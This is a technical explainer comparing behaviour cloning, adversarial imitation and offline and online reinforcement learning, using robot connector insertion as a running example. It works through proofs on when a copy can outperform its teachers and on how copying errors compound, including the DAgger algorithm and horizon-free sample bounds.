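# Imitation learning from human demonstrations compared with reinforcement learning: performance, data needs and human-likeness

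## Learning from demonstrations, from reward and from a fixed dataset

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a program for tasks that require many decisions in a row, such as steering a car or moving a robot's arm. In imitation learning, the program copies recorded behaviour, usually a person's. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that scores what happened, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. In offline reinforcement learning, which falls between the two, the program has to find a good way of acting from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and rewards, without trying any actions itself.

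### A robot arm, a plug and a socket

*Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (Kernbach, Bargmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that must push a car connector's plug into a socket whose position varies a little between attempts. A person supplied the examples by steering the arm with a hand controller. Twenty times a second, the control program receives a greyscale camera image and a reading of the forces and torques on the arm, and returns six numbers, the forces and torques to aim for next. The input is called the *state* and the output the *action*. The *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability, written π(a | s), to each action a in each state s.

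A state should include everything that affects what happens next, and a single observation often doesn't. When Kernbach and colleagues gave their network only the current image and force reading, the arm often touched the socket and then stood still until time ran out. Success rose as they added recent history, and they chose to include the last ten steps.

Each attempt is called an *episode*, and the number of decisions in it is the *horizon*, H. People needed about 120 decisions, or six seconds, to seat the plug, and Kernbach and colleagues stopped the arm after 300 decisions.

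Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, trained a second plug-inserting arm by reinforcement learning, with a limit of 190 decisions per attempt. In the simplest version of their set-up, the arm received a reward of 1 when a human operator judged the plug fully seated and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the total reward over an attempt, so the average return here is the success rate. Most researchers also multiply each reward by a discount factor γ for every decision that passes before it arrives. Nie and colleagues set γ to 0.999, which makes an insertion worth about 0.94 at the 60th decision and about 0.89 at the 120th. Speed therefore affects the return, but much less than success does.

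Now suppose the plug catches on the rim of the socket, and the arm can either push harder or tilt the plug back. The *Q-value* of an action is the expected return from taking that action in that state and following a given policy afterwards. If tilting leads to success eight times in ten and pushing three times in ten, their Q-values are 0.8 and 0.3, ignoring the discount. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a standard tutorial, give the recursion that lets a program estimate such numbers without waiting for the end of every episode:

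Q(s, a) = immediate reward + γ × (expected Q-value of the next state and the next action)

A tilt that brings no immediate reward but leads to a position with a value of 0.9 therefore has a Q-value of 0.999 × 0.9, or about 0.899. In this way, information about a success passes back, one decision at a time, to the moves that made it possible.

The last term, *occupancy*, is the share of a policy's decisions that fall on each state-action pair. An arm that spends 40 of 100 decisions pushing against the rim has an occupancy of 0.4 there. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses a discounted count instead of a share, with a visit at decision t counting as γᵗ. The policy's expected return is the sum, over all pairs, of each pair's count multiplied by its reward, so two policies with the same occupancy earn the same expected return whatever the reward is.

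### What each method maximises

The person or program whose behaviour the learner copies is the *teacher* (many papers write "expert"). *Behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation, treats the teacher's record as a set of N pairs, each a state with the action that the teacher took in it, and trains the policy to make those actions probable:

maximise (1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ), summed over the recorded pairs i = 1, …, N

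Reinforcement learning maximises the expected return:

maximise J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], summed over the decisions t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

Here rₜ is the reward at decision t, and E is the average over the episodes that the policy π itself produces. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), gives both objectives in nearly this form.

The two formulas use different information. Cloning uses the teacher's choices but not their consequences, so attempts that jam the plug and attempts that seat it carry equal weight in the sum unless someone has sorted the recordings first. Kernbach and colleagues trained only on successful demonstrations, so their choice of data reflected some knowledge of outcomes. The reward objective depends on the rewards and on the results of the policy's own actions. It includes no teacher, and no term in it favours moving the arm as a person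 would.

The stuck plug example shows that cloning and the reward objective can rank the same policies in opposite orders. Suppose the teacher, at the rim, tilts 70% of the time and pushes 30% of the time. Under cloning, a policy that tilts 70% of the time at that point scores −0.611 (with natural logarithms), one that tilts 90% of the time scores −0.765, and one that always tilts scores minus infinity, because it gives zero probability to pushing, which the teacher sometimes does. Under the reward objective, using the Q-values above and following the teacher's policy after that decision, the same three policies score 0.65, 0.75 and 0.80.

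Real actions are often continuous, like the six forces and torques, so the usual cloning loss is the squared difference between the predicted action and the teacher's. This is the same objective if the teacher's actions scatter around the prediction in a bell curve of fixed width, since the logarithm of that curve is a constant minus a multiple of the squared error. But if the teacher searches for the socket sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right, the best single guess is the middle, which means no movement. Kernbach and colleagues suspect this is why their arm froze when it was given no history. Gao and colleagues cite an insertion task with a tolerance of one millimetre on which squared-error cloning succeeded 6.7% of the time, while a form of cloning that can represent several distinct actions succeeded 83.3% of the time. A poor result from one kind of cloning is therefore weak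 evidence against cloning in general.

A good score on the cloning objective does not reliably predict success. Kernbach and colleagues compared two networks for reading the force sensor, and the one with the slightly lower prediction error (0.0333 against 0.0342) seated the plug in 80.0% of trials, against 96.7% for the other. They suspect this is because the error averages over all moments, while failures come from a few rare ones, such as a jam. Small errors also compound, because each one carries the arm into positions the teacher never recorded. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the learned policy reaches is called *distribution shift*.

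### Measuring how far apart two policies are

Much of the theory and several of the methods need a numerical distance between two policies, and they mostly use one of two measures. Here p stands for the teacher's probabilities at the rim (0.7 tilt, 0.3 push) and q for a learner's (0.9 tilt, 0.1 push).

*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is ½ (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. It is the largest gap between the probabilities of the same event under p and q, and it never exceeds 1.

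*KL divergence* averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the first of them:

KL(p‖q) = 0.7 × log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.154

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Its value here, 0.154, equals the gap between the two cloning scores above, −0.611 and −0.765, because maximising the cloning objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the teacher's recorded behaviour to the learner's policy.

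Unlike total variation, KL divergence depends on the order. KL(q‖p) here is about 0.116. The difference becomes drastic for a learner that always tilts, where KL(p‖q) is infinite but KL(q‖p) is only 0.357. The second order matters when reinforcement learning starts from an imitation of people and should not stray too far from it. Gao and colleagues write that arrangement as

J(π) − λ × KL(π‖π_ref)

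where π_ref is the *reference policy*, usually the imitation itself, and the KL term is an average over states. The number λ sets the strength of the pull. With λ at zero this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and a very large λ pins the policy to the imitation. In this order of the two policies, dropping one of the teacher's habits costs a finite amount, while taking up an action to which the reference policy gives almost no probability can cost a great deal.

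### Four settings

Cloning and online trial and error are the extremes, and two other settings combine features of each.

| Setting | Does the learner see rewards? | May it act in the environment? | What it has to match or maximise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No | No | Match the teacher's action in each recorded state |
| Adversarial imitation | No; a classifier's score takes their place | Yes | Match the teacher's occupancy |
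| Offline reinforcement learning | Yes, in the recordings | No | Maximise return, from the recordings alone |
| Online reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Maximise return |

Ho and Ermon introduced *adversarial imitation*. The arm practises with real plugs while a second network, the classifier, learns to tell the arm's state-action pairs from the teacher's. The arm receives a high score when the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the teacher's, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses that score as the reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) stress in their survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, that the method does not use the environment's own reward. This means nobody has to say whether the plug went in. Unlike cloning, however, the method needs practice time.

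In *offline reinforcement learning*, the learner does not practise for itself but trains on recordings of earlier behaviour, including the rewards. The recordings come from a *behaviour policy*, which is often a mixture of several people and older programs. Levine and colleagues point out that the learner is meant to act differently from the recorded behaviour, and presumably better, yet the recordings show only what happened when somebody acted as recorded. A learner can improve somewhat by *stitching*, which means joining the good approach from one episode to the good recovery from another. Further improvement depends on *coverage*, or how fully the dataset includes the states and actions that a good policy would visit. Gao and colleagues give the example of logs without a single successful insertion, where more failures may never reveal the right adjustment. Practical methods therefore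 keep the learned policy or its value estimates close to the data.

Working systems usually combine methods from more than one row of the table. Nie and colleagues trained an arm with online reinforcement learning, but each run also drew on 20 stored human demonstrations and began with ten human-assisted attempts. An arm that is rewarded only for success has nothing to learn from until it first succeeds, and human help makes that happen sooner. Kernbach and colleagues began with imitation and present their clone as a starting point for later reinforcement learning.

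### Where people use cloning

Cloning for driving goes back to ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) trained the first version on 1,200 simulated road images labelled with the correct steering, and named learning from a human driver as a next step. Pomerleau then described, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a version that learned in about five minutes from camera images paired with a human driver's steering.

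In 2026 behaviour cloning is the standard way to start training a robot foundation model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and returns movements. *Decoupling Intention from Trajectory* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to take a model already trained on images and text and fine-tune it on robot demonstrations. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) calls cloning the dominant paradigm in this research. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), datasets grew from tens of thousands of episodes steered by people to tens of thousands of hours across many kinds of robot, and reinforcement learning is used afterwards to refine the result.

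Language models are also trained first by imitation and later by reinforcement learning. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text written mostly by people. This is the cloning objective, with the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and a very large and varied group of writers as the demonstrators. The reinforcement learning stage often includes a KL penalty that discourages the model from moving far from the imitation-trained model.

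### What a comparison has to measure

The natural standard for judging an imitator's policy is the teacher's own average return. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert, though they list exceptions. Whether a copy can do better depends on what counts as a copy and on how the teachers differ from one another. In reinforcement learning, the reward does not limit the policy to the teacher's level, but the method still has to find the better behaviour.

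The data needs of imitation learning and reinforcement learning are hard to compare because the first depends on human demonstrations and the second mostly on robot practice time. Kernbach and colleagues recorded 300 demonstrations in 68 minutes. The policies cloned from them seated the car-door connector in all 90 test trials and averaged 92.8% success over five connector types. Nie and colleagues' robot arm took 45 minutes of practice to reach ten successful plug insertions in a row when rewarded only for success, and 15 minutes when also rewarded for estimated progress, though each figure comes from a single run. The plugs, tolerances and tests differ between the two studies, so the results cannot establish which method needs less data. They do show that a count of demonstrations leaves out practice time, which depends heavily on the quality of the reward.

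Researchers measure how human-like behaviour is by predicting what people will do next, by comparing statistics of behaviour, or by asking human judges. Human-likeness is separate from success, since a robot arm can insert every plug with a motion no person would make. A clone trained on recordings of a person may also not move like that person. The clones that Kernbach and colleagues trained took about 10% longer than people to insert a plug, and they reproduced a small wiggle that the software, not the operator, had added to the recorded movements to reduce friction.

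## Proofs about whether a copy can outperform its teachers

A policy that exactly reproduces the pooled behaviour of several teachers earns the average of their returns, so it can equal the best of them only when they are all equally good. The proof is short, but its conditions matter more because practical systems often break them, sometimes deliberately.

### Why an exact copy earns the average

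Suppose k teachers each record the same number of episodes, and let dᵢ(s, a) be teacher i's discounted occupancy count, so that the teacher's expected return is

J(πᵢ) = Σ dᵢ(s, a) × r(s, a), summed over all state-action pairs

Pooling the recordings averages the counts, which gives d̄ = (1/k) Σ dᵢ. Because return is linear in the counts, a policy whose own count is d̄ earns

J(copy) = Σ d̄(s, a) × r(s, a) = (1/k) Σ J(πᵢ) ≤ the largest J(πᵢ)

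If some teachers record more episodes than others, the average becomes a weighted one, which still cannot exceed the best teacher's return.

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that a single policy has the pooled count, even though the teachers differ and each may act partly from memory. In state s, this policy takes action a with probability d̄(s, a) divided by the total count for s. Apart from a detail about discounting, this is the share of recorded visits to s in which the teacher chose a, and behaviour cloning converges to that share as the data grow. Adversarial imitation aims at the same occupancy, so the limit covers both methods.

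As an illustration, two operators insert plugs into sockets, and any attempt that avoids the rim of the socket succeeds. The careful operator lands on the rim in 20% of attempts and then always tilts the plug, which succeeds 80% of the time. The hasty operator lands on the rim in 80% of attempts and then always pushes, which succeeds 30% of the time. Their success rates are 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, with an average of 0.70.

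A clone trained on the pooled recordings approaches carefully half the time and hastily half the time, so it reaches the rim in 50% of attempts. The hasty operator made four fifths of the recorded rim visits, so the clone pushes there 80% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40. Its overall success rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.70. This equals the average of the two operators' success rates, even though some of the clone's attempts combine a careful approach with a push, which neither operator ever did.

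The argument requires unlimited data and a perfect fit, so that the learned probabilities equal the recorded share of each action. The copy must also act by sampling from those probabilities and start in the same situations as the teachers, with the same equipment.

Whether a clone can outperform its teacher also depends on how the learner handles time. Laroche and colleagues describe an environment with one state, in which a teacher repeats one action n times and then takes a second action that ends the episode. With n = 4, one recorded action in five is the final one, so an ordinary clone ends the episode with probability 0.2 at every decision. Suppose only the final action brings a reward, of 1, and γ is 0.9. The teacher always earns 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. The clone earns about 0.714, because it gains more by finishing early than it loses by finishing late. The clone can no longer outperform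 the teacher if the learner weights each recorded pair by γᵗ, which lowers the probability of finishing to about 0.160, or if the policy receives the decision number t and can repeat the teacher's timing. Without discounting, expected visit counts can be infinite, in which case a matching memoryless policy may not exist.

### The propositions of *Transcendence*

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the limit a formal statement for models that learn by imitation, and then showed one way around it. They consider single decisions. A position x comes from a fixed distribution, one of k teachers (picked at random with equal chances) chooses a move y with probability fᵢ(y | x), and a reward r(x, y) scores the move. R(f) is the average reward of a policy f over a set of test positions. *Transcendence* means that the learned model f̂ does better than the best teacher:

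R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ), taken over the teachers i = 1, …, k

Their Proposition 1 states that a model never outperforms its best teacher when it samples from the distribution it learned, unchanged. The cloning loss is lowest when f̂ equals the mixture of the teachers, f̄ = (1/k) Σ fᵢ. Average reward is linear in these probabilities, so R(f̂) is the mean of the teachers' scores, which cannot exceed the best one. This is the occupancy argument with a horizon of one.

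A program can also sharpen the learned distribution before it samples. With a *temperature* τ, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a temperature near 0 selects the most probable move almost every time. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula, but it has the same limit at zero, and their proofs use only the limit.)

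By Proposition 2, always taking the most probable move beats the best teacher if and only if sampling does so at every temperature τ below some threshold. As τ falls toward zero, the average reward from sampling approaches that of always taking the most probable move, so by continuity a strict advantage at zero persists at temperatures close to zero.

The proposition still allows a gain that appears only at intermediate temperatures. Suppose a single teacher finds the right one of two moves 90% of the time in half the positions and 49% of the time in the rest. A copy that samples from the teacher's move probabilities is right 69.5% of the time, and one that always plays the most probable move is right 50% of the time, but one that samples at a temperature of 0.5 is right about 73% of the time.

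Propositions 3 and 4 describe teachers whose most probable move is always right. Proposition 3 has one teacher, who plays a random move with probability ρ and an optimal one otherwise. If the teacher plays at random 90% of the time (ρ = 0.9) and one of 30 legal moves is optimal, that move has probability 0.1 + 0.9/30 = 0.13 and every other move has probability 0.03. A copy at low temperature therefore plays perfectly.

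Proposition 4 replaces the noisy teacher with k specialists, each optimal in one area and random everywhere else. With ten specialists and 30 legal moves, the mixture gives the optimal move a probability of 0.13 and every other move 0.03, the same distribution as before. The test positions must span at least two areas, since otherwise one specialist is already perfect. The proposition's least realistic assumption about human teachers is that they guess uniformly at random outside their own area. Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess programs trained on human games, and two of the programs surpassed the highest-rated players in their data.

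### Scattered errors and shared errors

Low temperature acts as a vote among the recorded choices, and whether the vote helps depends on how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose every teacher finds the right move with probability 0.6 and spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over four wrong moves. Now suppose instead that every teacher plays the same tempting wrong move with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4. The copy's score, meaning the probability that it plays the right move, is then:

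| Temperature | Scattered errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.997 | 0.16 |
| Near 0 (commonest move) | 1 | 0 |

With plain sampling, the copy performs as well as its teachers in both columns, which follows from Proposition 1. Lowering the temperature makes the copy perfect in one case and makes it fail completely in the other.

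The correct move wins the vote if it is more common than each wrong move, even without a majority. Suppose two teachers each play the correct move 40% of the time, but one otherwise errs to the left and the other errs to the right. An equal mixture of the two gives the correct move a probability of 0.4 and each error 0.3, so the vote picks the correct move even though each teacher usually misses it. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) gives the same condition for a language model that produces several answers and submits the most frequent one.

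Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the scattered case with simulated teachers who wrote about fictional facts. Each of 100 teachers knew 20% of the facts and held randomly chosen false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of queries correctly when it gave its most probable answer, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to a single teacher's. The researchers made the teachers' errors independent by design, and they point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

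A copy can also learn a mistake that most of its teachers share, even when one specialist knows better. *Beyond the Best Teacher* (2026) describes this problem in training one language model from several teacher models, where averaging the teachers' distributions may suppress choices that only the strongest teacher favours. The paper proposes an extra training term that transfers the strongest teacher's preferences where its quality score clearly exceeds the others'. That score provides information about outcomes, which plain imitation does not have.

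For continuous actions, the mean takes the place of the vote, and a clone trained on squared error outputs it without sampling. If the ideal force is 10 newtons and two teachers apply 8 and 12, both are off by 2, but the clone applies exactly 10. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) states the general result that the error of the teachers' average is never larger than their average error. This guarantees only that the clone is at least as good as the average teacher. If the teachers apply 10 and 14 newtons, the clone applies 12 and is worse than the first teacher. The mean can also fail completely, as in the earlier example of searching left or right for the socket.

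### Teachers who choose what to answer

Proposition 1 assumes that every teacher is equally likely to supply the answer to any question. Abreu and colleagues dropped this assumption, which made it possible for a copy to outperform its teachers without a change in temperature. For example, a lawyer and a cryptographer might each be right 90% of the time in their own field and 20% of the time in the other's. On a test split evenly between the fields, each scores 0.55. If both answer every question, a copy that samples also scores 0.55. If each field's specialist instead supplies 90% of the recorded answers in that field, the copy scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83.

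For two teachers a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that such a gain requires

E[ (rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x)) ] > 0

where rₐ(x) is teacher a's expected reward on question x and g(a | x) is the probability that a recorded answer to x came from a. In words, the better teacher on a question must tend to be the one who answers it. Cunningham makes the same observation informally and adds a warning: on some subjects, such as conspiracy theories, the people who write most may be the least accurate, and a copy of them would then do worse than the average person.

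None of this contradicts the linearity argument. The lawyer and the cryptographer each score 0.83 on the questions they chose to answer, so the copy's score is still the average of the recorded performances. The copy beats both teachers only because the test makes the teachers answer questions they would usually have skipped.

### Copies that cannot fit their teacher's mistakes

The exact-fit condition can also fail in the learner's favour. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a student that learns to predict a number from a teacher's imperfect labels. The student chooses the closest fit from a restricted set of functions. The set must contain the true function, and it must be convex, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. Charikar and colleagues prove that

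student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where both errors are mean squared distances from the truth and the misfit is the mean squared distance between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. For example, suppose the correct force is 2 newtons everywhere, and the teacher's labels are 1 newton at half the positions and 4 at the other half. A student that can only output one constant settles on 2.5. The teacher's error is 2.5, the misfit is 2.25 and the student's error is 0.25, which is exactly the difference.

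The student's answer is the point in the convex set nearest to the teacher's. The lines from that point to the teacher and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the inequality. A student that fits its teacher perfectly has zero misfit and therefore no guaranteed gain. The guarantee also weakens the further the truth lies outside the set. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification with the cross-entropy loss, which behaviour cloning uses for discrete actions. Both results concern prediction error on a fixed set of inputs, so they don't guarantee a higher return in a task where the student's actions determine what it sees next.

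### What the limit leaves open

The limit applies to a learner that receives only recorded behaviour. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes it as a ceiling on performance that holds when there is no reward or other correcting signal.

Even crude information about reward can raise the limit on how well a copy performs. The single teacher at the rim tilts 70% of the time and succeeds 65% of the time. Successful tilts make up 56% of its attempts and successful pushes 9%. If the learner copies only these successes, it tilts 86% of the time and succeeds about 73% of the time. It still sometimes pushes because some of the recorded successes were lucky pushes. Zhang and colleagues mention a related method, the Decision Transformer, which learns which actions accompanied which returns and is asked for a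 high return at run time. Offline reinforcement learning uses rewards more fully and can also stitch together parts of different episodes. Human ratings supply a similar signal, and Cunningham argues that they draw on knowledge people use when judging work but cannot apply when producing their own.

A copied policy can also get past the limit with extra computation before each decision. For example, a chess program can let the policy suggest moves and then examine where each one leads. Abreu and colleagues found a similar gain on questions that required combining two facts known to different simulated teachers, so no single teacher could answer them. Their model was right 34% of the time when it answered directly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule, and more than 60% of the time when it could first write out the intermediate step. Proposition 1 does not cover even the 34% result,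 because it assumes that every test question can occur in the training data. Cunningham's list of ways a model might beat human teachers includes combining knowledge like this and having built-in assumptions that suit some pattern in the world better than people's do.

A robot may also be faster or more precise than its teacher's hands. *SAIL* (2025) describes a system that ran cloned policies on real robots at up to 3.2 times the speed of the demonstrations. That counts as outperforming the teacher only if the reward depends on speed. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, attribute such gains to movement that the demonstrations left unused. In a standard set of simulated tasks, human operators used between a third and two thirds of the movement that the controller allows per step. Li and colleagues merged consecutive commands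 wherever the sum stayed within that limit and trained a new policy on the result. On a task of moving a can, success rose from 92% to 96% and the average successful attempt shortened from 110 steps to 92. Doubling the speed everywhere cut success to 60%, because many of the merged commands required movements the arm could not make. Machine-generated demonstrations that already used 95% of the limit left almost nothing to gain.

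### Why inferring a reward is not enough

The remaining way past the limit is to work out what the teacher was trying to do and then do it better. One candidate is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from demonstrations and then runs reinforcement learning on it. But *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) points out that such methods typically look for a reward that makes the demonstrations appear close to optimal. If the teacher is optimal under the inferred reward, even a policy that truly improves on the teacher can't score higher.

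Ho and Ermon proved a sharper result for a common version of the method, in which the learner maximises the reward plus a bonus for randomness in its choices. If the inferred reward can be any function of state and action, with no penalty on its shape, the resulting policy has exactly the teacher's occupancy. The inferred reward rises on state-action pairs that the learner visits less often than the teacher and falls on pairs it visits more often, until the visit counts match. The earlier linearity argument then applies.

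If the choice at the rim is treated as a single decision, this method gives tilting a higher reward than pushing, by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The best policy under that reward plus the bonus again tilts 70% of the time. Removing the bonus afterwards would make the arm always tilt and raise its success rate from 0.65 to 0.80. But this is equivalent to setting the temperature to zero, and it would fail if the teacher usually chose the wrong action.

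*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents imitation as a game in which an adversary picks the reward that most favours the teacher over the learner, and the learner tries to do as well as the teacher whatever the adversary picks. If any reward is allowed, a learner that differs from the teacher in how often it visits each state and takes each action there will do worse under some reward, even if it does better under the true one. This need not hold if some rewards are ruled out. Brown, Goo and colleagues cite a proof by Syed and Schapire that a learner can be guaranteed to outperform its teacher if it knows which features of a state count for the true reward and which count against it. For example, a policy that seats more plugs than the teacher and uses less force does better under every reward that favours seating and penalises force.

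Rankings of demonstrations also narrow the possibilities. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, but it cannot account for one demonstration being better than another. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a condition under which an inferred reward is accurate enough to guarantee an improvement:

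best possible return − teacher's return > ε_Φ + 2 × ε_R / (1 − γ)

Here ε_R is the largest error in the inferred reward at any state, and ε_Φ measures how much the learned policy and the best policy differ in their visits to the features that make up the reward. The condition is easier to meet when the teacher is poor, because there is more room for improvement, but it is still very demanding over long horizons. For an arm that succeeds 65% of the time when perfect success is possible, with γ = 0.999 and ε_Φ at zero, the inferred reward would have to be accurate to within about 0.0002 at every state. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and learners in experiments have outperformed their teachers using inferred rewards that nobody had shown to be nearly that accurate.

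## Proofs about how copying errors grow and how many demonstrations are needed

A clone trained on a limited number of demonstrations sometimes acts differently from its teacher, and one difference can lead to more. Theorems about these mistakes put an upper limit on the gap between the two returns:

gap = J(teacher) − J(learner)

These theorems don't require a good teacher, so a small upper limit guarantees only that the learner is nearly as good as its teacher.

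### How one mistake leads to others

Suppose a car makes 100 steering decisions and earns a reward of 1 for each one that leaves it in its lane. The teacher never leaves the lane, and the clone makes a mistake in 1% of the situations that the teacher encounters. If the clone always recovers at once, each mistake costs one reward, so the average loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1. If it never recovers from its first mistake, the probability that it is out of the lane after t decisions is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and the average loss is

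Σ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) ≈ 37, summed over t = 1, …, 100

Researchers call this *compounding error*, and it gets worse as the task gets longer. With an error rate of 0.1%, the clone that never recovers loses 4.9 rewards over 100 decisions and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the number of decisions nearly quadruples the loss.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of the horizon. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it for tasks in which each decision can cost at most 1. If the learner disagrees with the teacher on a fraction ε of decisions, measured in the states that the teacher visits, then

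gap ≤ H²ε

The learner visits the same states as the teacher until its first mistake. The probability that it has made a mistake by any given decision is at most the sum of the error probabilities so far, which never exceeds Hε. In the worst case, it loses 1 at every decision after a mistake. Its expected loss at each decision is therefore at most Hε, and its total expected loss over H decisions is at most H²ε.

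For the car with an error rate of 0.1% and 100 decisions, the bound is 10, about twice the true loss. At 1% the bound is 100, which is not useful because the car cannot lose more than 100. Quadratic growth does occur, however. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence using its own previous output as input. An error rate of 1% in training leads to about 29 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100.

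### DAgger and the cost of recovering

The quadratic bound depends on the learner's accuracy in the teacher's states, but after a mistake the learner may be somewhere else. The algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed, *DAgger* (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the teacher's advice in the states that the learner reaches:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recordings.
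2. The current policy performs the task, and the program records the states it reaches.
3. The teacher labels each of those states with the action it would have taken there.
4. The learner adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, the program keeps the policy that performs best on validation data.

The teacher can also take some of the actions in early rounds, so that it doesn't have to label states that only a poor first policy would reach. Ross and colleagues found that it often worked best to let the teacher act only in the first round. In their tests, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a 3D racing game, where the teacher was a human, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program.

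How much DAgger helps in theory depends on the *recoverability parameter*, μ. μ is the most that a single wrong action can reduce the return if the teacher makes every decision afterwards. Equivalently, it is the largest difference in the teacher's Q-value between the teacher's action and any other action in the same state. If a car drifts out of its lane and the teacher needs three decisions to steer it back, μ is about 3. On a cliff road, the car can lose all the remaining return with one wrong turn, so μ can be as large as H.

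If the learner disagrees with the teacher on a fraction ε of decisions in the states that the *learner* visits, then

gap ≤ μHε

To prove this, Ross and colleagues consider a series of mixed policies, in which the learner makes the first t decisions and the teacher makes the rest. As t rises from 0 to H, the learner takes over from the teacher one decision at a time. On average over the H decisions, the learner chooses differently from the teacher with probability ε. Each different choice adds at most μ to the expected total loss, because the teacher then takes over, so the H changes together add at most μHε. For 100 decisions and an error rate of 1%, this bound is 3 when μ is 3. When μ is 100, it is 100, no better than the quadratic bound.

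DAgger uses repeated rounds to find a policy with a low error rate in the states it produces itself, so it measures each round's policy on that policy's own states. Retraining on all the data so far is a *no-regret* procedure, which means the average error over the rounds approaches the error of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. At least one round's policy must do as well as the average, and the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to μH.

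The two bounds use different error rates, so comparing H² with μH directly makes DAgger look somewhat better than it is. DAgger's ε is measured partly on states that the teacher would have avoided, where the right action may be harder to predict.

### Why longer demonstrations can make up for longer tasks

Both bounds depend on the learner's error rate but don't specify how many demonstrations it needs to reach that rate. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the usual way of calculating that number made cloning look worse than it is.

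The learner chooses among B policies, one of which is exactly the teacher's. An episode has H decisions and a total reward between 0 and R. In the older analysis, the learner's error rate after n demonstrations is of order log B / n. Each error can spoil the rest of the episode, so the gap between the teacher's and the learner's expected reward is of order RH log B / n. If each decision can earn up to 1, R equals H, and the number of demonstrations needed for a given gap grows as H².

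Foster and colleagues proved that if the teacher is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, cloning with the logarithmic loss satisfies

gap ≤ 8R log(2B/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The horizon does not appear. With R = 1, a million policies and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 140/n, so 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 whether the task takes 50 decisions or 5,000.

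The improvement comes from counting episodes that contain any mistake instead of counting individual mistakes. An episode in which the learner disagrees with the teacher reduces the total reward by at most R, however many disagreements it contains. Because the learner and the teacher visit the same states until they first disagree, the probability of a disagreement somewhere in the episode is the same whichever of them is acting. The proof can therefore switch between the teacher's states and the learner's without an extra factor of H. The logarithmic loss suits this argument because the log-probabilities of the teacher's actions in an episode add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence.

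Longer demonstrations are more informative because they give an imperfect clone more chances to differ from the teacher. If the clone with a 1% error rate makes mistakes independently, it differs from the teacher at least once in 63% of demonstrations of 100 decisions. The chance that it matches the teacher throughout five such demonstrations, or one demonstration of 500 decisions, is less than 1%. A clone with that error rate would still lose 37 rewards, but a learner that had seen a few long demonstrations would probably have rejected it.

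This depends on using the same parameters at every time step, as a single neural network normally does. If the learner instead trains a separate policy for each time step, choosing each from b candidates, a mistake in the 40th policy can show up only in the 40th decision of each demonstration. Longer episodes then add more policies to learn without adding evidence about the earlier ones.

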